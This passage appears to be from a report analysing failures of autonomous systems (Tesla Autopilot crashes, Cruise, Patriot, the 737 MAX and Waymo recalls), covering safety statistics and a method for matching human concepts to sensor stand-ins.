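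The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify vehicles crossing the car's path. The collision warning and emergency braking were meant for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. The car could also brake for an object it couldn't classify, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The remedy would have been different if the software had confused trailers with clouds, because Tesla could then have trained it on more pictures of white trailers.

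Other manufacturers' emergency braking systems had the same limitation. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked several companies about their systems, and none had designed them for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. In the agency's track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing vehicle. The agency found no defect, and NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) records that it closed the investigation in January 2017.

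The bright sky may still have made the truck harder to detect. But an NTSB brief describes a March 2019 crash in which another Tesla struck the side of a semitrailer crossing a Florida highway. That crash happened before sunrise, so glare from a bright sky is a poor explanation for it.

### "Highway" and "attentive driver"

The Williston crash also involved two different categories of road. Tesla's manual told owners to use automatic steering only on highways that have no crossing traffic because vehicles enter and leave by ramps. The car had its own category of "preferred" roads, which included the road where Brown died, a four-lane divided highway with junctions where trucks could turn across traffic. Autopilot remained available even on roads outside the preferred category.

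The car also estimated whether its driver was paying attention by measuring the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. A driver could pass this test with a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, or fail it while watching the road with both hands in their lap. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of Brown's last trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings, six of which progressed to a chime. At or below 72 km/h, it would have given a hands-off warning only on certain curves.

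The two drivers should have been able to see each other for up to 10.4 seconds, so an attentive driver in Brown's position would have had time to recognise that the truck was turning across the road and brake. Brown died in the crash, so investigators could not ask him what he thought the car could detect. He may have kept his hands off the wheel for long periods because he believed the car would handle crossing traffic, or because he had decided to accept a known risk.

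The NTSB recommended that manufacturers make such systems unavailable outside the conditions they were designed for. Tesla shortened the time before the hands-off warning and made it depend partly on the type of road, but when the NTSB reported in 2017, drivers could still turn on Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

### Key Largo and the Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a 2019 Model S on a two-lane road near Key Largo, Florida. He told police at the scene that he had dropped his phone and looked down, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

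This time Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, among other things, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. The car did not brake even though its representation of the scene was fairly accurate, and McGee said that it gave him no warning either.

McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's setting of 45 mph (72 km/h). CleanTechnica (2025) describes the dispute over what the system should have done next. Pressing the accelerator normally means that the driver wants to go faster and has taken charge of the speed. McGee was looking for his phone, and the pedal's position could not distinguish this from a deliberate press. The same ambiguity can arise in other crashes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver who crashed into a house in Texas, killing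 a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

The Key Largo case also provides rare direct evidence of what a driver believed. McGee testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). He testified long after the crash and had an obvious reason to shift some of the blame to Tesla, but his account is consistent with the surveys in which many owners treated partial automation as self-driving.

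The victims' side sued McGee, who settled, and then took Tesla to trial. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla argued a distracted driver had caused the crash and Autopilot had nothing to do with it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the plaintiffs' expert criticized the conditions in which Autopilot would operate, the monitoring of drivers, the triggers for warnings and emergency braking, and the information Tesla gave to users. Judge Beth Bloom let the claim about inadequate warnings go to trial partly because owners might struggle to find the risks described in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

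An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Benavides case was the first of these trials in which the victim was outside the car and had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and the rest to Tesla. Tesla was to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

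Tesla has appealed. In a brief supporting Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that punitive damages are unjustified because Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla had worked to reduce misuse, and the driver was mostly at fault. It also argues that the award exceeds legal limits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief in July, lists the appeal as pending.

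The appeal could eliminate most of the damages without settling any technical question. The case went to the jury under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The verdict therefore supports the claim that Autopilot's design and warnings contributed to the crash, but it is much weaker evidence than a log showing why the car didn't brake.

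### A person under a robotaxi

The Cruise crash involved the concept of a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about six metres with her underneath, reaching 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

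Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and Cruise published the technical review in January 2024. The car had detected the woman before it hit her, but its software no longer tracked her after the impact. The software wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, and it was programmed to pull over out of traffic after such a collision. One of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

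Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the lane. The rule became dangerous because the software had misidentified the type of collision and had no separate check for a person under the car. A human driver would have reasoned that a person who had just disappeared from in front of the bonnet might be under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

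No operator sat in the taxi, so the beliefs that mattered afterwards were those of regulators and the public. Cruise's first public account described the car braking and left out the dragging, even after staff had learned of it. Its lawyers found that employees had played the full video in meetings with regulators without pointing out that the car had moved again, and that internet problems had sometimes interrupted the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

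### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings the following year.

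The Patriot's software compared the aircraft's flight path with a target profile for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. The profile was based on many such missiles from around the world, so it was much broader than the threat from Iraq required. A jet descending towards the battery fitted the profile, so the crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

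The crew also sent a radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. They received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Silence could mean an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a fault, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited what the crew could learn from other units. They fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

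The board found that the crew's training had focused on recognising general types of threat and had taught too little about identifying false alarms. In early April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

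That trust might have made sense in a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software wrongly identified an aircraft as a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would be wrong. The Defense Science Board noted that many batteries could observe the same aircraft, which multiplied the opportunities for error.

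### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft appeared at risk of stalling. MCAS represented "nose too high" with the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the active sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots kept pulling it up until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. The pilots could feel the aircraft diving and had other instruments that contradicted the sensor, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual, so they had no mental model to explain why the dive kept returning. Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the symptoms as a familiar fault and quickly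 switch off the motor that moved the tail. A crew flying the same aircraft the day before had done so, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. In March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered it again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and the crew switched off the motor that moves the horizontal stabilizer. They then couldn't move the stabilizer by hand at the speed they were flying, and turned the motor back on. The crash killed 157 people. Telling pilots about MCAS had narrowed their mental-model gap but had not made the system safe. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once for each high reading.

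### Where the failure types fit

Smart and colleagues' four types apply to all of these cases to some extent. The types cover failures to identify objects, translate intentions, run tests and warn people.

| Case | Types that fit | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Syntactic (unstable labels); semantic (no crossing outside marked places) | The deliberate pause before braking; the distracted operator |
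| Tesla, Williston | Semantic (no provision for crossing traffic) | The manual stated the road limits, but the car didn't enforce them |
| Tesla, Key Largo | Warning | The car detected the hazards and still didn't brake |
| Cruise | Syntactic (wrong type of collision); semantic (pulling over without checking for a person) | The company's silence towards regulators |
| Patriot | Semantic (over-broad profile); warning (little training on false alarms) | The Tornado's probable equipment fault |
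| 737 MAX | Syntactic (false reading); warning (nothing in the manual) | The decision to rely on one sensor |

Testing failure is the least informative of the four categories because it could go in almost every row. After an accident, anyone can name a test that would have revealed the problem.

A bigger weakness is that all four types concern something people failed to find out or pass on. In several of these cases, the developers already knew the relevant facts when they made their design choices. Uber knew that its pause delayed braking, Tesla knew which roads Autopilot was meant for, and Boeing knew that MCAS used one sensor. A court that looked only for missing information could conclude that a clearer manual would have been enough, when the better remedy was a different design. The scheme fits Cruise best, because its software misidentified an event and nobody seems to have anticipated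 the consequences.

### Hindsight, selection and rates

The Tempe table looks damning because the reader knows that the object was a woman crossing the road. Most bicycles in a traffic lane travel along it, so the prediction at 2.5 seconds would usually have been right. Dobbe notes that knowing the outcome also makes it easy to blame the operator. The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the operator's failure to watch the road, according to the Thai newspaper The Nation. But the same investigation found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had created the conditions for her long distraction.

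Investigators also depend on companies for much of their evidence. In the Williston case, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret the car's data. In the Tempe case, Uber supplied both the data and the reassuring simulation of its new software.

Deaths, lawsuits and new technology attract investigations, while needless braking and near misses usually don't. Published cases therefore over-represent cars that failed to recognize a hazard, though the Patriot cases show that a false alarm can be deadly when the machine responds by firing. Minor incidents can be hard to interpret even when a company records them. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, including 25 in which another vehicle hit them from behind. Careless human drivers could have caused these rear-end collisions, but so could test cars braking for things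 that weren't there.

Case reports seldom contain the data needed to calculate a fatality rate, but the Tempe report comes close. Uber's cars had travelled the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, with one death. That rate is more than 150 times the American average that year of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. But the comparison selects this route because somebody died there, and any short route with a fatal crash would have a high rate. A fair rate would also include the miles Uber's cars drove without killing anyone in Pittsburgh, San Francisco, Toronto and elsewhere.

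## Recalls and safety records of driverless fleets

US law requires a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect to report it to NHTSA, even if the defect hasn't hurt anyone. These reports cover failures that accident investigators seldom examine, such as a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo has filed them since 2024, and this section relies mainly on its filings.

Waymo owns all the affected cars and updates their software itself, so "recall" is an odd word for the process. In four of its first six recalls, it had finished the update before it filed the report. Each recall covers every car that could run the faulty software, so the number of vehicles recalled reflects the size of the fleet, and most of those cars never showed the faulty behavior.

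Press counts of Waymo's recalls differ. Waymo filed six between February 2024 and June 2026, matching the count in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It filed two more in November 2026, bringing the total to eight.

| Recall | Human concept | What the system did with it | Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 444 systems | A truck on tow | Predicted the wrong path for a pickup towed backwards at an angle | Two cars hit the same pickup; no injuries | New software |
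| June 2024, 672 systems | A solid pole | Gave a utility pole a low "damage score" | One car hit the pole; no injuries | New software and a corrected map |
| May 2025, 1,212 systems | A barrier across the road | Detected gates and chains badly, or responded badly | 16 collisions; no injuries | New software |
| December 2025, 3,067 systems | A school bus picking up or dropping off children | Stopped, then calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off | 12 citations; no collisions | Software that gives priority to staying stopped |
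| May 2026, 3,791 systems | A flooded road | Detected the water and drove on slowly | One event, in an empty car | Temporary limits on where and in what weather the cars drive |
| June 2026, 3,871 systems | Freeway roadworks | Missed closure signs, or put other hazards first | 13 events | New software, data on planned works, more remote help |
| November 2026, 4,488 systems | A closed freeway lane | Entered the lane and kept driving | 11 events; no collisions or injuries | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
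| November 2026, 4,488 systems | An officer directing traffic | Followed the officer's directions until something hid the officer | One collision | New software |

### Detecting, interpreting and ranking

Most of these cars did detect what they needed to respond to. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. A person who suspected that the water was impassable would have stopped. A better sensor would have made no difference, because the software could already represent "possibly impassable water" but on faster roads could slow the car instead of stopping it.

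On the day of the event, Waymo applied a temporary remedy that narrowed the operational design domain without changing the driving software. It used weather-related controls and map changes to make its cars less likely to encounter a flood on a fast road. In a letter sent three weeks later, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy.

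The utility pole was a failure of interpretation. Waymo's perception software gives objects a damage score, presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with them would do. Some such score is necessary, because a car shouldn't brake as hard for a plastic bag as for a concrete block. In May 2024 a car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden pole that had a low score. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

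- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The pole had a low damage score.
- It was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood near it that the car would have avoided.

In most places at least one of these would have been false, and the car would have missed the pole despite the wrong score. Errors like this are therefore hard to find by watching a fleet drive well.

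The Waymo cars that hit the towed pickup detected a vehicle but predicted its movement wrongly. The pickup was being towed backwards, at an angle to the tow truck and partly in the next lane. A person would see one vehicle dragging another and expect them to move together. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the first car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup several minutes later. Two human drivers could also have hit it, but they would have made separate mistakes, whereas the Waymo cars were running the same software.

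The collisions with gates and chains are harder to classify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes 16 collisions, seven that NHTSA had raised and nine that Waymo added, to how the cars detected the barriers or how they responded, without separating the two. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but in all six reports up to June 2026 it is blank or marked as not reported. Readers have to take the cause from a sentence or two elsewhere in the form, which the company writes and may word with legal liability in mind.

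Even so, the cases show that a car has to handle a flooded road or a school bus in at least three steps, and that it can succeed at one step but fail at the next. It has to detect the road or bus, represent what it means for driving, and rank that against its other goals.

### Stopping for a school bus, then leaving

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. Drivers must stop and stay stopped. In late 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too soon.

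Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", a category that includes both public buses and school buses. This is reasonable when a city bus is trying to pull out. A software release in August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on because its software gave more weight to getting out of the way than to staying put.

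The rule about priority vehicles predated the fault and had not caused it before. The new prediction method may well have been better overall, but it gave the old rule false information. Waymo writes that the software "reasoned" that it should proceed, but a person reasoning about a stopped school bus would first consider why it had stopped. Grimm warns about this sort of verb.

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side. A news report of this one event led NHTSA to open an investigation. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judges that similar incidents had probably happened already, based on its discussions with Waymo and the roughly two million miles the company's cars were covering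 each week.

Waymo eventually linked 12 traffic citations to a faulty software release, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove very roughly 16 million miles while cars were running that release, or about one citation per 1.3 million miles. No car hit anyone, so a comparison of crash rates would not have revealed the fault.

### The question sent to Michigan

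Waymo finished updating the cars' software on 17 November 2025. When it announced the recall in December, it said it believed the fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January, the Austin school district had used cameras on its buses to document 23 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing them, and a spokesperson said the incidents had continued after the recall, Education Week (2026) reported.

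The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one incident in detail. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children on the other side of an undivided road. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

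The car's software correctly stopped and asked the right question, but the human assistant answered it wrongly. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why. The assistant may have had a poor view, or may have understood "active signals" differently from whoever wrote the prompt. The December remedy mainly addressed cars that calculated they were in the way, and this car passed the bus for a different reason.

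Five human drivers also passed the same bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people make this mistake before deciding on the recall. The human drivers probably hadn't noticed the bus, didn't know the law or didn't care. The Waymo car stopped correctly, contacted a remote worker in Michigan and then drove on, a sequence that seems peculiar to driverless cars.

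NHTSA had already asked about remote assistance in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent that December. It asked what role the assistants play and how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents.

In November 2026 the agency opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car. The remedy was therefore incomplete, but it may still have helped. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the update, and about a year has passed since, so failures could have become much rarer per encounter and still have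 produced more incidents in total. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). If that holds up, changes made after the recall may have fixed the remaining problem.

### Roadworks and the freeway ban

A lane that workers have closed with cones is still physically drivable. A lidar would measure clear tarmac with gaps between the cones, some wide enough for a car. Drivers treat the row as a wall because they know the cones mean the lane is closed, and the people working behind them depend on drivers staying out.

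On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Phoenix events to the cars' failure to recognise the signs. It attributes the Bay Area events to the cars' failure to recognise the construction zone "and/or" their giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car with only the second problem might have recognised the construction zone and driven into it anyway.

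Waymo filed its first version of the report on 17 June, before the remedy was ready, and promised improvements in general terms. In the 2 July version, it specified that the new software would recognise construction zones better, rank them more appropriately against other hazards, and slow the car if it detected that it might already be in one. Waymo also added better information about planned works and more ways for remote assistants to help. These changes were sensible because they dealt with recognition and ranking separately and included a fallback in case both failed. Freeway rides had resumed on 25 June.

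The remedy did not prevent further incidents. Eight more occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to the recall documents described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incursion by three cars on US Route 101 to 5 November.

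A different kind of failure attracted more public attention. On Interstate 280, police were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back everyone behind them. A Waymo car tried to overtake and went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Overtaking a slow vehicle is normally fine, but in a traffic break a driver has to recognise that the patrol cars are slow on purpose and that everyone must stay behind them. The video can't show whether the car's software failed to identify the police cars or identified them but treated them as ordinary slow traffic.

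California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, and this was the second halt of the year (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

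On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. It had no final remedy by the end of the month, and Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now. The second concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. If the car moved because it could no longer detect the officer, its software treated an instruction as valid only while the person giving it was in view. People know that "wait there" still applies when a lorry passes in between. Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

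Within a year, regulators or Waymo had found three remedies inadequate: the one for school buses, the changes made after Phoenix, and the June software for roadworks. In each case Waymo corrected the failures it had analysed, but the cars then failed in situations that people would consider the same kind. A driver understands "closed lane" as a single concept, while a developer may have to treat it as a long list of arrangements of cones, signs, barriers and police cars, and nobody can be sure when the list is complete.

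### Tesla's recall

NHTSA had been through a similar sequence with Tesla. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update meant to keep drivers more attentive while Autopilot was on. The agency closed its investigation the following April, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part. It concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, and that Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers had allowed this to become dangerous. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the updated software were still crashing.

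The two companies' problems involved different sides of the mental-model gap. NHTSA criticized Tesla over what drivers believed and how the car monitored them. A Waymo passenger's beliefs about the car don't affect how it behaves at a school bus. Waymo's problems came from the machine's representations and priorities, and occasionally from a remote assistant's answer.

The difference also affects what the companies' safety figures mean. A crash rate for partial automation measures the driver and the system together. If drivers catch most of the system's errors, the rate can be low even if the system would crash often on its own, and it will rise if a smoother system leads drivers to stop watching. Waymo's rate is a better test of whether a driverless fleet is safe because it comes much closer to measuring the system alone, although remote staff contribute to it.

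### The average record

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November. The company also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

The calculation itself is simple:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile / human drivers' crashes per mile)

Waymo knows how far its cars have driven and must report their crashes to NHTSA, but human drivers' crash rate is harder to determine. In its earlier published comparisons, Waymo estimated that rate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the areas where its cars operate, then raised it to account for unreported minor crashes. It counted every crash involving its own cars, including those where someone else hit them.

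Each of those estimates could be wrong, but the result allows for large errors. A reduction of 82% means 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100. If Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate were double the true rate, human drivers would have had 50, and the reduction would still be 64%. The estimate would have to be more than five times the true rate for the advantage to disappear.

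The best outside check uses insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. In a 2024 study, the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo, and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars, so modern brakes and airbags don't explain the result. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it wasn't fully independent, and it covers less than a tenth of Waymo's present mileage.

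The average human driver seems the right benchmark for deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all, because the rides Waymo replaces are driven by the human population as it is. Some critics object that this average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or sixteen years old, so a machine that beats it might not beat a sober adult who is paying attention. That is true, and the sober, attentive adult is a good target for engineers.

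A stronger objection is that there is too little data on deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argued that it was too early to draw conclusions about them, though the fleet had driven fewer miles at the time. At the American average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three in 270 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would not quite rule out, at 95% confidence, a true rate as high as the national average. That average also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for city taxis. The figure for serious crashes is encouraging, and it would be surprising if a fleet with so few of them turned out to have many deaths, but there is not yet enough data to compare death rates directly.

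### Safer on average, and still strange

Neither kind of evidence would have been enough alone. An investigator who studied the Atlanta bus in depth could have found the conflict between the two rules, but not how often it arose. Fleet records showed when the fault began, which release introduced it and how many citations followed. They also show whether a remedy worked, which a report on a single crash cannot. But the fault did not show up in the crash average, because none of the cars hit anybody.

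A driverless fleet can have a better average safety record than human drivers and still be recalled, because the record and the recalls mostly reflect different mistakes. Driverless cars avoid the many crashes that drink, phones and tiredness cause, but their software adds a much smaller number of failures of its own. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and a driverless fleet has 180. Even if all 180 were of kinds that an attentive person would never cause, there would still be 820 fewer injury crashes.

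The benefit may not reach everyone. Suppose road workers were the victims in 10 of those 1,000 human crashes and in 30 of the fleet's 180. Total crashes would have fallen by 82%, but crashes involving road workers as victims would have tripled. These numbers are invented, and Waymo reports no injuries from its freeway incursions. But the recalls tend to involve people who rely on a particular signal to protect them, such as cones, a stop arm or a raised hand.

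Fleet failures also come in batches. Seven cars entered Bay Area roadworks on one day because they shared software, whereas human drivers' lapses are mostly unrelated to one another. Treating those seven failures as independent would overstate how much they reveal about the long-run rate. A fault that appears overnight in several thousand cars could do a lot of damage before it visibly changed an average built up over years.

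The same property makes repairs much faster. Waymo installed its June remedy in every driverless car within two weeks. Human drivers in Austin will presumably keep passing school buses, because no authority could correct all of them that way.

Some events are hard to assign to either side. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit the child, causing minor injuries. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car exercised appropriate caution there. Many drivers slow down outside a school in the morning because they expect a child they can't yet see. Drivers who don't slow down would have hit the child harder. The event counts as one injury crash in the statistics, whatever NHTSA concludes.

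California's regulator banned Waymo from freeways because of the kind of failure involved, without waiting for it to cause injuries. Most of the miles behind Waymo's excellent average safety record come from other roads, since the company opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025 and has halted them twice since. One could object that the ban sends passengers back to human drivers, who crash more, but that objection is weaker for freeways than it would be for city streets, where the state has left Waymo's service alone.

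## Written descriptions, tests and the duty to disclose limits

Waymo learned how its software handled closed lanes mostly after its cars had driven into them. People can look for such mismatches in a written description, before they affect driving, by pairing each human term with its corresponding sensor and algorithm, as Grimm and colleagues proposed.

### Pairing words with sensors

The procurer begins by listing nouns (things the machine must recognise or handle), verbs (actions it must recognise or carry out) and modifiers (properties that matter to the task, such as "hot"). The developer then discloses which sensor detects each thing and how, and explains which motors and sensors the machine will use for each action.

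The procurer then combines these terms into relationships, such as "confront a person after detecting one", and states assumptions about them. "Hot" might mean at least 35°C, and "box" might mean a cardboard box within a certain size range. The description ends with a set of scenarios, each a complete example of the task with its surroundings and the expected sequence of events.

Each part has its own tests. Software engineers call a test of a single component a unit test, and Grimm and colleagues borrow the term for a test of a single word. A person detector might pass if its rates of false alarms and misses stay below agreed limits. The developer can test the logic of the relationships separately, to tell whether an error came from a misidentified object or a bad instruction.

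Their example is a robot that patrols a building and raises the alarm if it finds anyone without a pass. The first two columns of this table follow their specification. The third column gives illustrative cases where the human term and its stand-in differ.

| Human term | What the robot uses | Where the two can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A person-shaped blob in an infrared camera's line of sight | Someone crouching behind a pallet |
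| Equipment | An obstacle that a laser detects at knee height and that isn't a wall | A thin table leg |
| Space | The building's blueprint, with doors and windows marked | A partition that builders added later |
| Security pass | A radio tag that the robot can read within ten feet (3 m) | A stolen tag |
| Patrol | Visiting every accessible place at a set rate, with little backtracking | A route so regular that a thief can learn it |
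| Detect | The laser or camera registers a new object from several positions | Someone who leaves before the robot has moved |
| Confront | Moving within three feet (1 m) of the person and asking for a pass | Someone who can't hear the request |
| Verify pass | The reader scans a known tag | A tag in the pocket of somebody else nearby |
| Raise alarm | Sending a wireless signal | A dead spot behind metal shelving |

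Comparing two rows reveals a weakness that Grimm and colleagues don't mention. The robot stands three feet from the person it is questioning but can read a tag ten feet away, so an intruder who stays close to the guard could pass the check on the guard's tag.

The table also gives the developer and the procurer something specific to negotiate. The developer has to list the laser's known failures, which include tall, thin objects and bright daylight. The procurer can then change the building to limit the situations the robot meets, for instance by putting thin objects in containers, fitting backs to the tables and keeping the robot out of sunlit areas. Or the developer can add a vertical laser scanner so that the robot can distinguish more situations.

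### The endless confrontation

The procurer's relationships look reasonable. The robot should always patrol and always look for people. After detecting a person, it should confront them and then verify their pass. If the verification fails, it should raise the alarm.

Suppose the robot meets the guard. It detects a person, moves closer, asks for a pass, reads the tag and finds nothing wrong. It returns to its patrol, but the guard is still there, so it detects a person and confronts the guard again. This repeats as long as the guard stays in view. Each relationship would pass a simple test by itself, but the robot loops because it has no representation of "someone I have already checked".

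Grimm and colleagues repair the specification by adding the verb "track". Finding a sensor and tests for the new verb isn't easy. One infrared blob looks much like another, so if the guard walks behind a shelf and comes out again, the robot has to work out whether this is the same person. A tag could identify the guard, but not a visitor without one. Uber's test car had a similar weakness, since its software discarded an object's history whenever the label changed. If two people are in the building at once, the specification also needs another relationship and a modifier for the number of people.

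The assumptions reveal more gaps. The procurer may expect the guard to make a round once an hour and always turn the lights on, so somebody has to specify what the robot does when the guard comes early and leaves them off. Intruders may crouch or sit, so the person detector needs more tests. If the procurer assumes that the robot can view the whole building, the robot can raise an alarm when stacked goods hide a large part of it. This is one of the best ideas in the example, because the robot then reports the broken assumption instead of continuing to rely on it.

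### What an 80% detection rate means

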